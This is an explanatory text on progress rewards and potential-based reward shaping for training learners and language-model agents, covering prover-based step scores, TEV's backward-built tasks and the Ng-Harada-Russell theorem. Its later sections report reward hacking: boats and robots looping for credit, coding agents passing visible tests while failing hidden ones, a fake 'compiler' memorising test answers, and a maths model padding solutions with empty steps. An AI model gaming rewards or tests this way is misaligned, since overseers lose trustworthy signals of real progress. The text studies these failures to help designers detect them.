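Suppose a program is developing two solutions to the same problem but can continue only one. The latest step lowered the first solution's chance of success from 60% to 55% and raised the second's from 30% to 50%. A program that ranks the solutions by their current chances keeps the first, even though its last step was a mistake. Scoring each solution by the change in its chance of success gives the first −0.05 and the second +0.20.

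The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution, and Setlur and colleagues give this job to a model they call the prover. If $\mu$ is the prover, the progress made by taking step $a$ in state $s$ is

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s),$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the prover's chance of a correct answer before the step and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is its chance afterwards. The score that guides the model in training, $\pi$, combines this with the model's own chance of success after the step:

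$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight given to progress. The first term is still needed because a solution can improve a lot yet have poor prospects.

Using the model in training as the prover adds nothing, because the usual training method already calculates how much each step changes the model's own chance of success. A very strong prover is useless too, because it can solve the problem from almost anywhere, so its chance of success stays near 100% whether a step is good or pointless. A very weak prover can't distinguish good steps from pointless ones either, because it fails after both.

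One way to build a prover of intermediate strength is to let the original model try several times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the model's chance of succeeding in one attempt is $p$, its chance in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. The table compares two steps, one that leaves the model with a 10% chance and a better one that leaves it with 20%.

| Attempts by the prover | Chance after the weaker step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
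|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 17 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 97% | 100% | 3 points |

The steps are easiest to tell apart here when the prover gets four attempts. Setlur and colleagues similarly found that a prover with four attempts guided the search for solutions to MATH problems better than one with two or 32.

They tested the method on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Searching with the progress score improved accuracy by more than 8% over writing complete solutions and choosing among them with an outcome judge. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, training with the progress score improved accuracy by more than 7% over training with an outcome judge, and matched the latter's accuracy about six times as fast.

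A prover can also be weaker than the model it helps. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model, and it remained useful after both had surpassed its original ability. For the 27-billion-parameter model's search, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter model itself. A weaker prover may better reveal which steps make a problem easier, because a stronger one would solve the problem with or without them.

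This evidence comes from problems with short answers that a program can check. Trained judges can also fail on unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models mostly fail on maths problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

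Two papers propose ways to rely less on a judge's opinion. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical reasoning, to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary prose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step against a formal specification of its inputs and outputs. It argues that a trained judge brings back the opacity and the opportunities for reward hacking that checkable final answers had removed. But these checks require a precise specification for each step, which many of an agent's actions on a computer lack.

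### Tev and tasks built backward from the answer

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, avoid this problem by building each task from its solution. They wanted training tasks for agents that work through dozens of commands, with a progress score that needed neither human labels nor a trained judge. Their collection has 1,170 tasks in seven areas of computing and mathematics.

In one of these, the agent has to build a clean database from six months of messy retail records. A program first generates the correct customers, products and transactions, which the researchers call the latent world. It writes them out as ordinary data files and then damages the files according to a recorded plan, for example by deleting some records and duplicating others. The agent sees only the damaged files and the instructions. The program keeps the originals, so the correct final database and every correct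 intermediate table are known.

The designers divide the task into checkable parts, nine in the retail example, and give each part $v$ a weight $w_v$. The weights add up to 1. After each turn, a program compares the agent's files with the latent world and gives every part a raw score between 0 and 1. A part's credit, $\tilde{c}_v$, is the lowest raw score among that part and everything it depends on. The progress measure for state $s$ is the weighted sum:

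$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\,\tilde{c}_v(s).$$

The links between tables, for instance, depend on the customer, product and transaction tables. If the customer and product tables are perfect but the transaction table scores 0.4, links that score 0.9 earn only 0.4. A correct sales total earns nothing if the agent built it on a worthless transaction table.

These parts make up the finished work, unlike the extra heartbeats, which were a sign that people hoped was linked to survival. $\Phi$ reaches 1 exactly when a separate, strict checker would accept the result. Before using a task, Hu and colleagues confirm that the score rises as a reference solution proceeds, that it falls when someone destroys finished work, and that 14 ways of cheating all score zero.

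For training, they set the total reward for an attempt to

$$R = \text{pass} + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where *pass* is 1 if the agent submits work that the strict checker accepts and 0 otherwise, and $s_T$ is the state in which the attempt ends. An agent that fails with 80% of the weighted parts in place receives 0.2, and one that succeeds receives 1.25.

The standard form of potential-based shaping, which the next section explains, would cancel the credit for $\Phi$ at the end of the attempt, so the total reward would depend only on success. Hu and colleagues deliberately let partial progress count too. Like the TravelPlanner study, they compare attempts in groups, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns zero. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time. With a 1% chance, they will all fail 92% of the time. Hu and colleagues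 used 24 attempts per task, which lowers these figures to 29% and 79%. Their untrained 27-billion-parameter model fully solved about 3% of the tasks.

A test of how much the extra credit helped used 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the retail task, half of the groups with an untrained model and half with a trained one. All 192 attempts earned zero for success, but $\Phi$, the measure of progress, differed between attempts in every group, so training could still favour those that had got further.

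The parts of $\Phi$ measure how much of the correct result exists, much like the stages of the five-stage project. They don't measure how hard the rest will be for this agent, so $\Phi$ is not a chance of success. In the same experiment, some attempts ended at 0.90, and one completed the database but ran out of room before submitting it. Under the experiment's limits, a score of 0.90 evidently did not mean a 90% chance of passing.

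The reward still puts every success above every failure, since a success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. A policy that always succeeds therefore remains the best. But the reward can rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and its failures end at 0.9 on average, while another succeeds 20% of the time and its failures end at 0.1. Their average rewards are

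$$0.1 \times 1.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 \approx 0.33$$

$$0.2 \times 1.25 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.27$$

so training would favour the policy that succeeds half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee for hard tasks, where a model may start at 3% and every realistic improvement is smaller than that.

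The trained version of the 27-billion-parameter model is called TEV-27B. On 18 long computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, training raised the share of successful attempts from 12% to 16%. With five attempts at each task, the model solved five of the 18 at least once, up from three. The paper's claim that TEV-27B matches GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is based on this five-attempt result, but both of those models succeeded in 28% of single attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was also used to test T1, TEV-27B rose from 76.4% to 79.4%.

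These gains reflect the new tasks as well as the new reward. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks but rewarded only success. It averaged 0.25 on the benchmark's own graded scale, no better than before training, while the model with progress credit averaged 0.29. Complete solutions differed much less. The model with progress credit succeeded in 7% of attempts instead of 6% and solved two of the 18 tasks at least once instead of one, which could easily be due to chance. It showed a larger advantage in computation, using 9.0 GPU-hours per training step instead of 16.7, probably because the system had to throw away and replace fewer groups of identical failures.

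## Paying for progress without changing the goal

Even with a good measure of progress, a designer can reward it in a way that draws the learner away from the goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes how this happened to Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle had a target 1,000 metres from the start. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding toward the target but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

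On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant target during one half of each lap and about 40 metres farther away during the other half. If every metre gained earns the same credit and metres lost carry no penalty, 25 laps earn as much credit as the whole ride to the target, and the learner can earn more by continuing to circle.

Retellings of the story differ. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* calls the circles tiny, and Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a reward for keeping the bicycle balanced. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the original passage, which has the wide circles and the one-sided reward for direction. Parr's version would carry a different risk, because a rider that earns credit for every moment upright has a reason to avoid any turn that might cause a fall, including the turn toward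 the target.

David Andre and Astro Teller had similar trouble with a soccer-playing robot. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This account comes from a personal communication to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and is less detailed than the one about the bicycle.

Both learners earned credit for making progress and lost none for undoing it, so they could earn credit for the same progress repeatedly.

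### Charging for lost ground

Russell and two colleagues found a general remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number Φ(s) to every state $s$. They call it a potential, and it serves as the progress measure. Whenever the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds this credit to the original reward:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

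At each step, the learner receives the new state's Φ, discounted by γ, minus the old state's Φ. For the soccer robot, Φ could be 1 when the robot touches the ball and 0 when it does not. With γ = 0.99, the robot would gain 0.99 for making contact and lose 1 for breaking it, so vibrating against the ball would earn nothing.

Their theorem is that this credit leaves the best policies for the original reward the best, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ. They need not be accurate. The reason is that nearly all the payments cancel. Suppose the learner passes through states $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Discounted back to the start, the credit for its three steps is:

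$$\begin{aligned}
\text{step 1:}\quad & \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\\
\text{step 2:}\quad & \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\\
\text{step 3:}\quad & \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)
\end{aligned}$$

The learner gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ at step 1 and loses exactly that amount at step 2. The same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ one step later. After $N$ steps, only two terms remain:

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

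If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the attempt continues, so the total credit approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$. After 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the first term is about 0.00004 times the current value of Φ.

The learner cannot influence $-\Phi(s_0)$, because it was in $s_0$ before it acted. The credit therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. Chance events don't affect this, since the credit adds up to the same total on every possible run. Klassen adds that the result applies to good policies as well as the best ones. A policy that falls half a point short of the best under the original reward still falls half a point short with the credit.

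Ng and colleagues also proved that the formula is necessary, in a limited sense. If a designer rewards moves between states by any other rule, that rule makes a wrong policy the best one in some task. Ignoring discounting, suppose a rule adds a net 0.01 for each trip around some loop. If the task's final reward is small enough, the learner does better by going around the loop forever than by finishing. If the rule instead subtracts a net 0.01 per trip, the learner will avoid the loop even in a task where going around it is right but earns only 0.005 per trip.

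A designer who knows the task in detail may find other kinds of credit that don't change its best policies. Doubling every reward preserves the best policies in any task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve them in a given task. But a designer can use the formula without knowing how the environment responds to the learner's actions.

### A line with two squares and a goal

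In a simple example, a learner starts at state A and can move to B. From B, it can move to the goal or back to A. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Suppose the designer pays a bonus of 1 for each step forward. A learner that shuttles between A and B forever earns the bonus on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9801} \approx 50.3.$$

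The best policy is never to reach the goal, because a learner that goes straight there earns only $1 + 0.99 \times (1 + 10) \approx 11.9$.

If the designer uses the formula with Φ set to 1 at A, 2 at B and 0 at the goal, the step from A to B gives a reward of $0.99 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$, and the step back gives −1.01. With discounting, each round trip loses about 0.02, and an endless series of trips totals −1. The step from B to the goal gives the final reward of 10 minus 2, so going from A to B and then to the goal returns $0.98 + 0.99 \times (10 - 2) = 8.9$.

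| Credit | Shuttling forever | Finishing | Lead of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 1 per step forward | 50.3 | 11.9 | −38.4 |
| Φ = 1, 2, 0 | −1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Φ = −2, −1, 0 | 2 | 11.9 | 9.9 |

The 2-point deduction for reaching the goal only takes back the credit the learner held at B. The learner would lose that credit on leaving B in either direction.

The designer could also keep the simple bonus and raise the final reward. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 49 is just enough to make finishing better than shuttling. At γ = 0.999, it must be about 499, because the learner gives more weight to later bonuses. With no discounting, no final reward is large enough. In Klassen's version, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward and a step back give a total of 1, so a learner that repeats them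 long enough collects more than any fixed final reward.

The last row of the table is a counterexample to a common explanation of the theorem. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle of states gives the learner a net benefit from shaping. But with Φ at −2 for A and −1 for B, each round trip earns about 0.04. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more carefully that a learner may earn credit on a loop, but the discounted total is the same for every policy, so looping cannot raise it. Here that total is 2, whether the learner loops or finishes.

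Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the γ and use the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is usually a small error, but it can change the best policy. On the line with Φ at 1, 2 and 0, the plain difference makes shuttling worth 0.50, because each gain comes one step before the equal loss and is discounted slightly less. If the final reward were 1 instead of 10, finishing would be worth only 0.01, and the learner would shuttle. With γ included, finishing would be worth −0.01 and shuttling −1.

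### When the attempt ends early

The cancellation leaves the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on the state in which the attempt ends. This term vanishes for endless attempts, but most real attempts end. If Φ is not zero in the last state, the learner keeps some credit and can choose its actions to keep more.

Suppose the learner is at B, where Φ is 2. It can stop there or make one last try at the goal, which succeeds 15% of the time and otherwise ends the attempt with nothing. The final reward is 10, so the try is worth 1.5 on average. Ignoring discounting, if the learner keeps its 2 points when it stops at B, it will stop rather than try, even though stopping earns nothing under the original reward.

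The designer can fix this by setting Φ to zero at every ending, including an early stop. The learner then loses its 2 points whether it stops or tries. Stopping is worth −2 and trying is worth −0.5, so the learner tries. Trying is better by 1.5, the same as it would be without any credit.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived this rule and gave a more extreme example. From one state, a learner can enter either of two goals. The first gives no reward but has a Φ of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 but has a Φ of 10. At γ = 0.99, the learner receives 990 for entering the first goal and 109.9 for entering the second. It chooses the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

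In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had tried to fix this by giving no credit for the final step. That does not work, because the same difference can arise one step sooner. If the state just before the worthless goal has a Φ of 1,000, the learner receives the credit on arriving there and never has to give it back. Ng and colleagues had required zero credit for actions taken from a goal state, but a learner takes no actions once the attempt is over. Grześ concludes that the value of Φ at the goal itself is what matters.

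When a time limit ends an attempt, the learner's current state counts as the ending. Its Φ must be zero for that attempt, but it can keep its usual value in attempts that continue past it. The learner also needs the time remaining as an input, or it will receive a penalty it couldn't have predicted.

The problem shrinks as attempts get longer. The navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) has a limit of 324 steps and a γ of 0.99, so the leftover credit is at most 3.9% of the largest Φ. With a limit of 20 steps, it could be as high as 82%.

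Leftover credit can also affect several learners at once. Grześ considers a game in which two players' choices lead to a shared result of +10, +9 or −10. Normally, no pair of strategies that leads to −10 is stable, because one player can do better by switching alone. If the designer gives that ending a large enough Φ and leaves it in place, both players settle on the worst result, and neither can gain by switching alone.

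Some designers leave the term in on purpose, as Hu and colleagues did with the 0.25Φ in their reward for TEV.

The leftover term also explains why the planner that looked three moves ahead followed its credit into a dead end. The planner treats any state three moves away as an ending but counts that state's Φ in full. All its guidance comes from this term, which the theorem requires to be zero. If the designer set Φ to zero there, the credit would cancel within each plan, and the planner would have no more guidance than it had without credit.

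Grześ found the same conflict in R-max, a program that builds a map of its task and assumes that unexplored states are as good as possible. When R-max plans, it treats unexplored states as endings. Setting Φ to zero in those states makes the credit useless for exploration, however well the designer has chosen Φ elsewhere. Grześ proved that R-max stays optimistic with any Φ of zero or higher in unexplored states, so a designer can give higher values to the ones that look closer to the goal.

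### Credit as a starting expectation

Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping does the same thing as giving the learner different expectations at the outset. His proof concerns programs that keep a table of estimates. Each entry, $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward the program expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. After a step that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the program corrects the entry:

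$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the previous one. The learning rate, α, sets how much of that difference each update corrects.

Wiewiora compared two learners that have the same experiences. The shaped learner receives the credit $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ at every step. The unshaped learner receives no credit, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in state $s$. If $Q$ stands for the shaped learner's table, the two errors are:

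$$\begin{aligned}
\text{shaped:}\quad & r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\\
\text{unshaped:}\quad & r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in the new state, so it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two lines become identical. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount after the first step. The unshaped learner's entries are still higher by exactly Φ, so the same argument applies to every later step.

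The two learners also choose the same actions. Within any one state, the unshaped learner's estimates are all higher by the same number, so the differences between estimates are the same for both learners. The choices match whether the learners always take the action with the highest estimate, occasionally try something at random, or use the common method of choosing actions with probabilities that depend on those differences.

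On the line from A to the goal, the shaped learner with Φ set to 1 at A, 2 at B and 0 at the goal behaves like an unshaped learner that starts with estimates of 1 point at A and 2 at B. The unshaped learner favors B at first because its estimate there is higher. As it gains experience, its estimates for moving forward approach 9.9 at A and 10 at B, regardless of their starting values.

So credit given by the formula guides early learning, but its influence fades as experience gradually overrides the expectations it created. A designer can therefore leave it in place, rather than having to decide when to withdraw it, as with a flat bonus.

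Because of this equivalence, a poor Φ does the same harm as poor starting estimates. Wiewiora warns that if a learner starts with estimates below the true values, the time it needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the task. High estimates are safer when actions have predictable results, because they lead the learner to explore, much as the small penalty for hunger may have done in the four-room grid.

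The ideal Φ would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Parr points out that a planner that starts its estimates at zero would then need only one round of calculation. Designers rarely have those values, so they use a rougher measure of progress.

Wiewiora's result applies most directly to programs with a separate table entry for every state. He suggests that the designer of such a program might as well set the starting estimates and leave the reward alone. Many current learners use neural networks, in which changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Setting a network's starting estimates to chosen values is harder, so the credit may still be useful in practice for these learners.

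### Best policies and actual learners

The theorem concerns which policies are best. It does not guarantee that a learner will find one of them quickly, or even within the training budget.

In an example from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, a learner crosses a grid with lava in it, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt. A natural choice for Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Φ then rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and it must also be 0 at every other ending, including death in the lava.

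At half the starting distance, Φ is −0.5. The best possible step forward gives 0.12 credit, but a step into the lava gives 0.5 because ending the attempt resets Φ to 0. Over the whole attempt, the credit adds up to 1 whether the learner dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. An experienced learner takes this into account, but a beginner that has never reached the goal may have learned only that stepping into lava gives more credit than any other step it has tried.

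The designer can improve Φ by adding 1 to it everywhere except at the endings. A step forward now earns 0.11, and a step into the lava loses 0.5. The step that reaches the goal also earns 1 point less, but every policy's total falls by the same amount, so the best policies do not change. The two versions of Φ are therefore equally good by the theorem's standard, although they change what a beginner learns first.

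Positive values also have a drawback, because they slightly penalize waiting. At γ = 0.99, a learner loses 0.01 for every step it stays in a state where Φ is 1. It gains 0.01 for every step it stays in a state where Φ is −1, or 3.24 over 324 steps without discounting. The discounted total of the shaping rewards is still the same for every policy, but anyone watching the learner's raw score could mistake standing still for progress.

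The theorem also doesn't help a training method that uses only the total reward for each attempt. If Φ is zero at every ending and the method discounts rewards properly, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every attempt from the same start, so eight failures that tied at zero remain tied. To benefit from Φ, the method would have to use the shaping rewards at individual steps.

*PGPO* (2026) does this for language-model agents on multi-turn tasks. It estimates a potential for certain states from statistics over a group of attempts, then uses the change in potential at each step to decide how much credit or blame that step deserves. It starts from the formula of Ng and colleagues, but it applies the differences in potential to the training signal rather than adding them to the reward, and it estimates the potential from the attempts instead of using a fixed Φ. The original theorem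 therefore does not settle whether PGPO preserves the best policies.

### Potentials for robots and from language models

Robot designers often reward the level of a measure rather than its improvement. *Benchmarking Potential-Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compares the two forms on a humanoid robot learning to walk. In the direct form, the robot receives Φ as a reward at every step. In the potential-based form, it receives credit for raising Φ.

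Suppose Φ measures how closely the robot follows a commanded speed, and Φ reaches 0.9 and stays there for 500 steps. The direct form adds 450 points to the total reward before discounting. The potential-based form adds about 0.9 when the robot gets up to speed, then subtracts 0.009 per step.

If following the commanded speed is part of the goal, a direct reward for it is right and belongs in the original reward, since the robot ought to keep doing it. If following the speed matters only because it helps the robot learn to walk, rewarding it directly gives the robot a second goal.

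The size of a direct reward also matters more than the size of a potential-based one. Jeon and colleagues write that designing and tuning rewards is often the main difficulty in this kind of work, and warn that a badly designed reward can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. If the designer makes a direct reward ten times larger, it may outweigh everything else. Making Φ ten times larger only shifts every policy's total by the same larger constant. This can still speed up or slow down learning, so the potential-based form needs tuning too, but a mistake does less harm.

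Several researchers now use an AI model to supply Φ. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes it from a language model's judgments. By the theorem, those judgments can be wrong without changing which policies are best. However, according to the paper, a bad Φ can slow learning without limit by leading the learner to explore the wrong places. The pilot experiment omitted the shaping to save computing time, so it is still unknown whether this model's judgments help or hinder learning.

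*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to keep improving Φ during training. The guarantee can still hold when Φ changes, but when the learner leaves a state, the designer has to subtract the value of Φ that applied on arrival. Suppose Φ(B) is 2 when the learner arrives at B, and the model lowers it to 1 before the learner leaves. If the designer subtracts 1 instead of 2, the learner keeps an extra point and the rewards don't cancel.

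### Advice that does not fit the formula

Because a potential assigns values only to states, it can't be used to favor one of two actions that lead from the same state to the same result. Suppose a writing teacher wants to reward the novelist for outlining a chapter before drafting it. If the finished chapter and everything else that affects the rest of the book are the same either way, the formula gives both methods the same reward.

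Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to accommodate such advice by assigning potentials to state-action pairs. Advice can also influence which actions the learner tries while leaving its reward unchanged. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, some advice is sound only in this form. The learner tries the recommended action more often but judges it by the original reward, so bad advice shows up in the results.

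Designers may also prefer credit that breaks the rule, because it is easier to write. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards that a language model writes for tasks with rare success, and notes that these rewards carry no guarantee. Some include penalties for making no progress. A bonus at every step is more dangerous than such a penalty, because it can give the learner a reason to put off finishing.

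Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the learner from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but it can still change the best policy. Suppose a goal with a reward of 10 is five steps away, and a detour to a milestone would make the route fifteen steps. At γ = 0.99, the detour reduces the discounted value of the goal from 9.5 to 8.6. A bonus of 2 for the milestone more than offsets this loss, so the learner takes the detour even if the milestone doesn't help it reach the goal.

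The designer can turn this bonus into a potential by including in the state whether the learner has reached the milestone. Φ is then 2 from the milestone until the attempt ends, when it returns to zero. The learner receives nearly 2 points at the milestone and loses them again by the end, so the detour leaves it 0.9 points worse off. It may still take the detour early in training, before it has learned what the milestone is worth.

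## Noticing when the credit has replaced the goal

The soccer robot that vibrated against the ball seemed to be improving to anyone who looked only at its reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a learner raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. Potential-based shaping protects against reward hacking in the long run, but many designers use credit without that protection because it is easier to write or they want failed attempts to earn something. Those designers have to look for hacking in the record of what the learner did.

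### Four patterns and their signs

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. They score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a program raced. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20 percent more on average than human players, without having to finish the course. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

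The boat in the lagoon collected the same credit repeatedly by hitting three targets over and over, whereas a boat on a normal lap hits many different ones. This doesn't show in the total score, but it does in a list of individual rewards. A designer can therefore divide the number of rewards by the number of different things they were for, and watch whether the ratio grows. The length of attempts is a rougher sign, because longer attempts can also mean that the learner has taken on harder work. Yang and colleagues monitored attempt length while training T1 and saw no runaway growth, although T1's attempts did become longer.

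A learner may also *stop near the goal*, if it can keep its credit and the last step is risky or laborious. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, measures this with a "high-progress failure rate", the share of attempts with a progress score above 0.8 that nevertheless fail:

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \Phi > 0.8).$$

The rate was much lower when the study calculated progress from the data behind the website than when it used surface features or a language model's assessment. A high rate is only a reason to look closer, because the last step may be hard, as in the five-stage project with the risky stage at the end. The suspicious attempts are those in which the agent stops with time left and never tries the last step.

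The third pattern is *doing only the easy milestones*. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, but the researchers hid a second set that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results, while a hidden test would require both in one query.

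Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often far lower. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, but 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

Lack of skill can also produce this gap, so the researchers claim too much when they call it a measure of reward hacking. An agent that honestly tries to build a database may get each feature working but fail to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused much of the problem. Whatever the cause, the visible score overstated how much working software the agent had built. When credit comes from several milestones, this pattern shows up as rising success on the easy ones and flat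 success on the hard ones.

In other cases the learner *only appears to make progress*. One agent in the SpecBench experiments wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work can just run the same test command several times, and the language model judging it may still give the reward. Agents may also call a search tool and then guess the answer without using the results, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

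Designers can easily reward unnecessary activity by accident. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training system for voice assistants, adds 0.1 for every successful use of a tool and subtracts 0.1 for every failed one. Four failed conversations that would all have scored zero might then score 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the model can learn from the differences. But ten successful lookups add a full point before discounting, whether or not the caller needed them. Designers can look for activity that changes nothing, such as a repeated command with the same output. For a search tool, they can replace the results with irrelevant ones and see whether the answer changes.

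### Why simplified rewards are so easy to exploit

These designers could have been more careful, but care has limits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the learner is trained on. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the total that policy π earns on average under each. The pair is *hackable* if the learner could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

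$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from π to π′ then counts as an improvement during training, although it makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safer because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

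The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room on some runs and skip it on others. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which earns 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a learner can freely adjust its action probabilities, any proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other.

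The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that the learner can adjust at least one policy in the allowed set slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best under the proxy does not avoid the problem, because the learner can still make such adjustments. Restricting it to a finite list can avoid the problem, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this. The list needs at least three policies whose action frequencies do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally.

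The theorem doesn't apply to potential-based shaping, because this shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total and so doesn't change how the policies rank. It also keeps the final reward, so it isn't a simplification.

The theorem does not show that training will find a harmful change. The reward Hu and colleagues used for TEV is hackable by this definition because it can misrank two imperfect policies, but a policy that always succeeds is still the best. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is far too restrictive and argues that a useful one would count only results below a set level of true reward as hacking. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict.

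More training makes reward hacking more likely, because the learner tries more policies and follows smaller gains. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. If credit and success rise together in the first week of training, that is little evidence that they will still do so in the fourth.

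### Padding a solution to earn more step scores

Process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. Using one as a training reward is riskier, because training reinforces whatever the reward model scores too highly.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before this training and 30.6% after being rewarded only for correct answers. When they added the judge's step scores to that reward, it solved 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training problems, and it got worse later.

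The model had learned to write many short, empty steps. In this training setup, a correct answer was worth 5 and each step up to 1, so six vague steps could earn more than a correct answer. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the judge scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Its steps later shrank to single words and an emoji, and its total reward reached 146.

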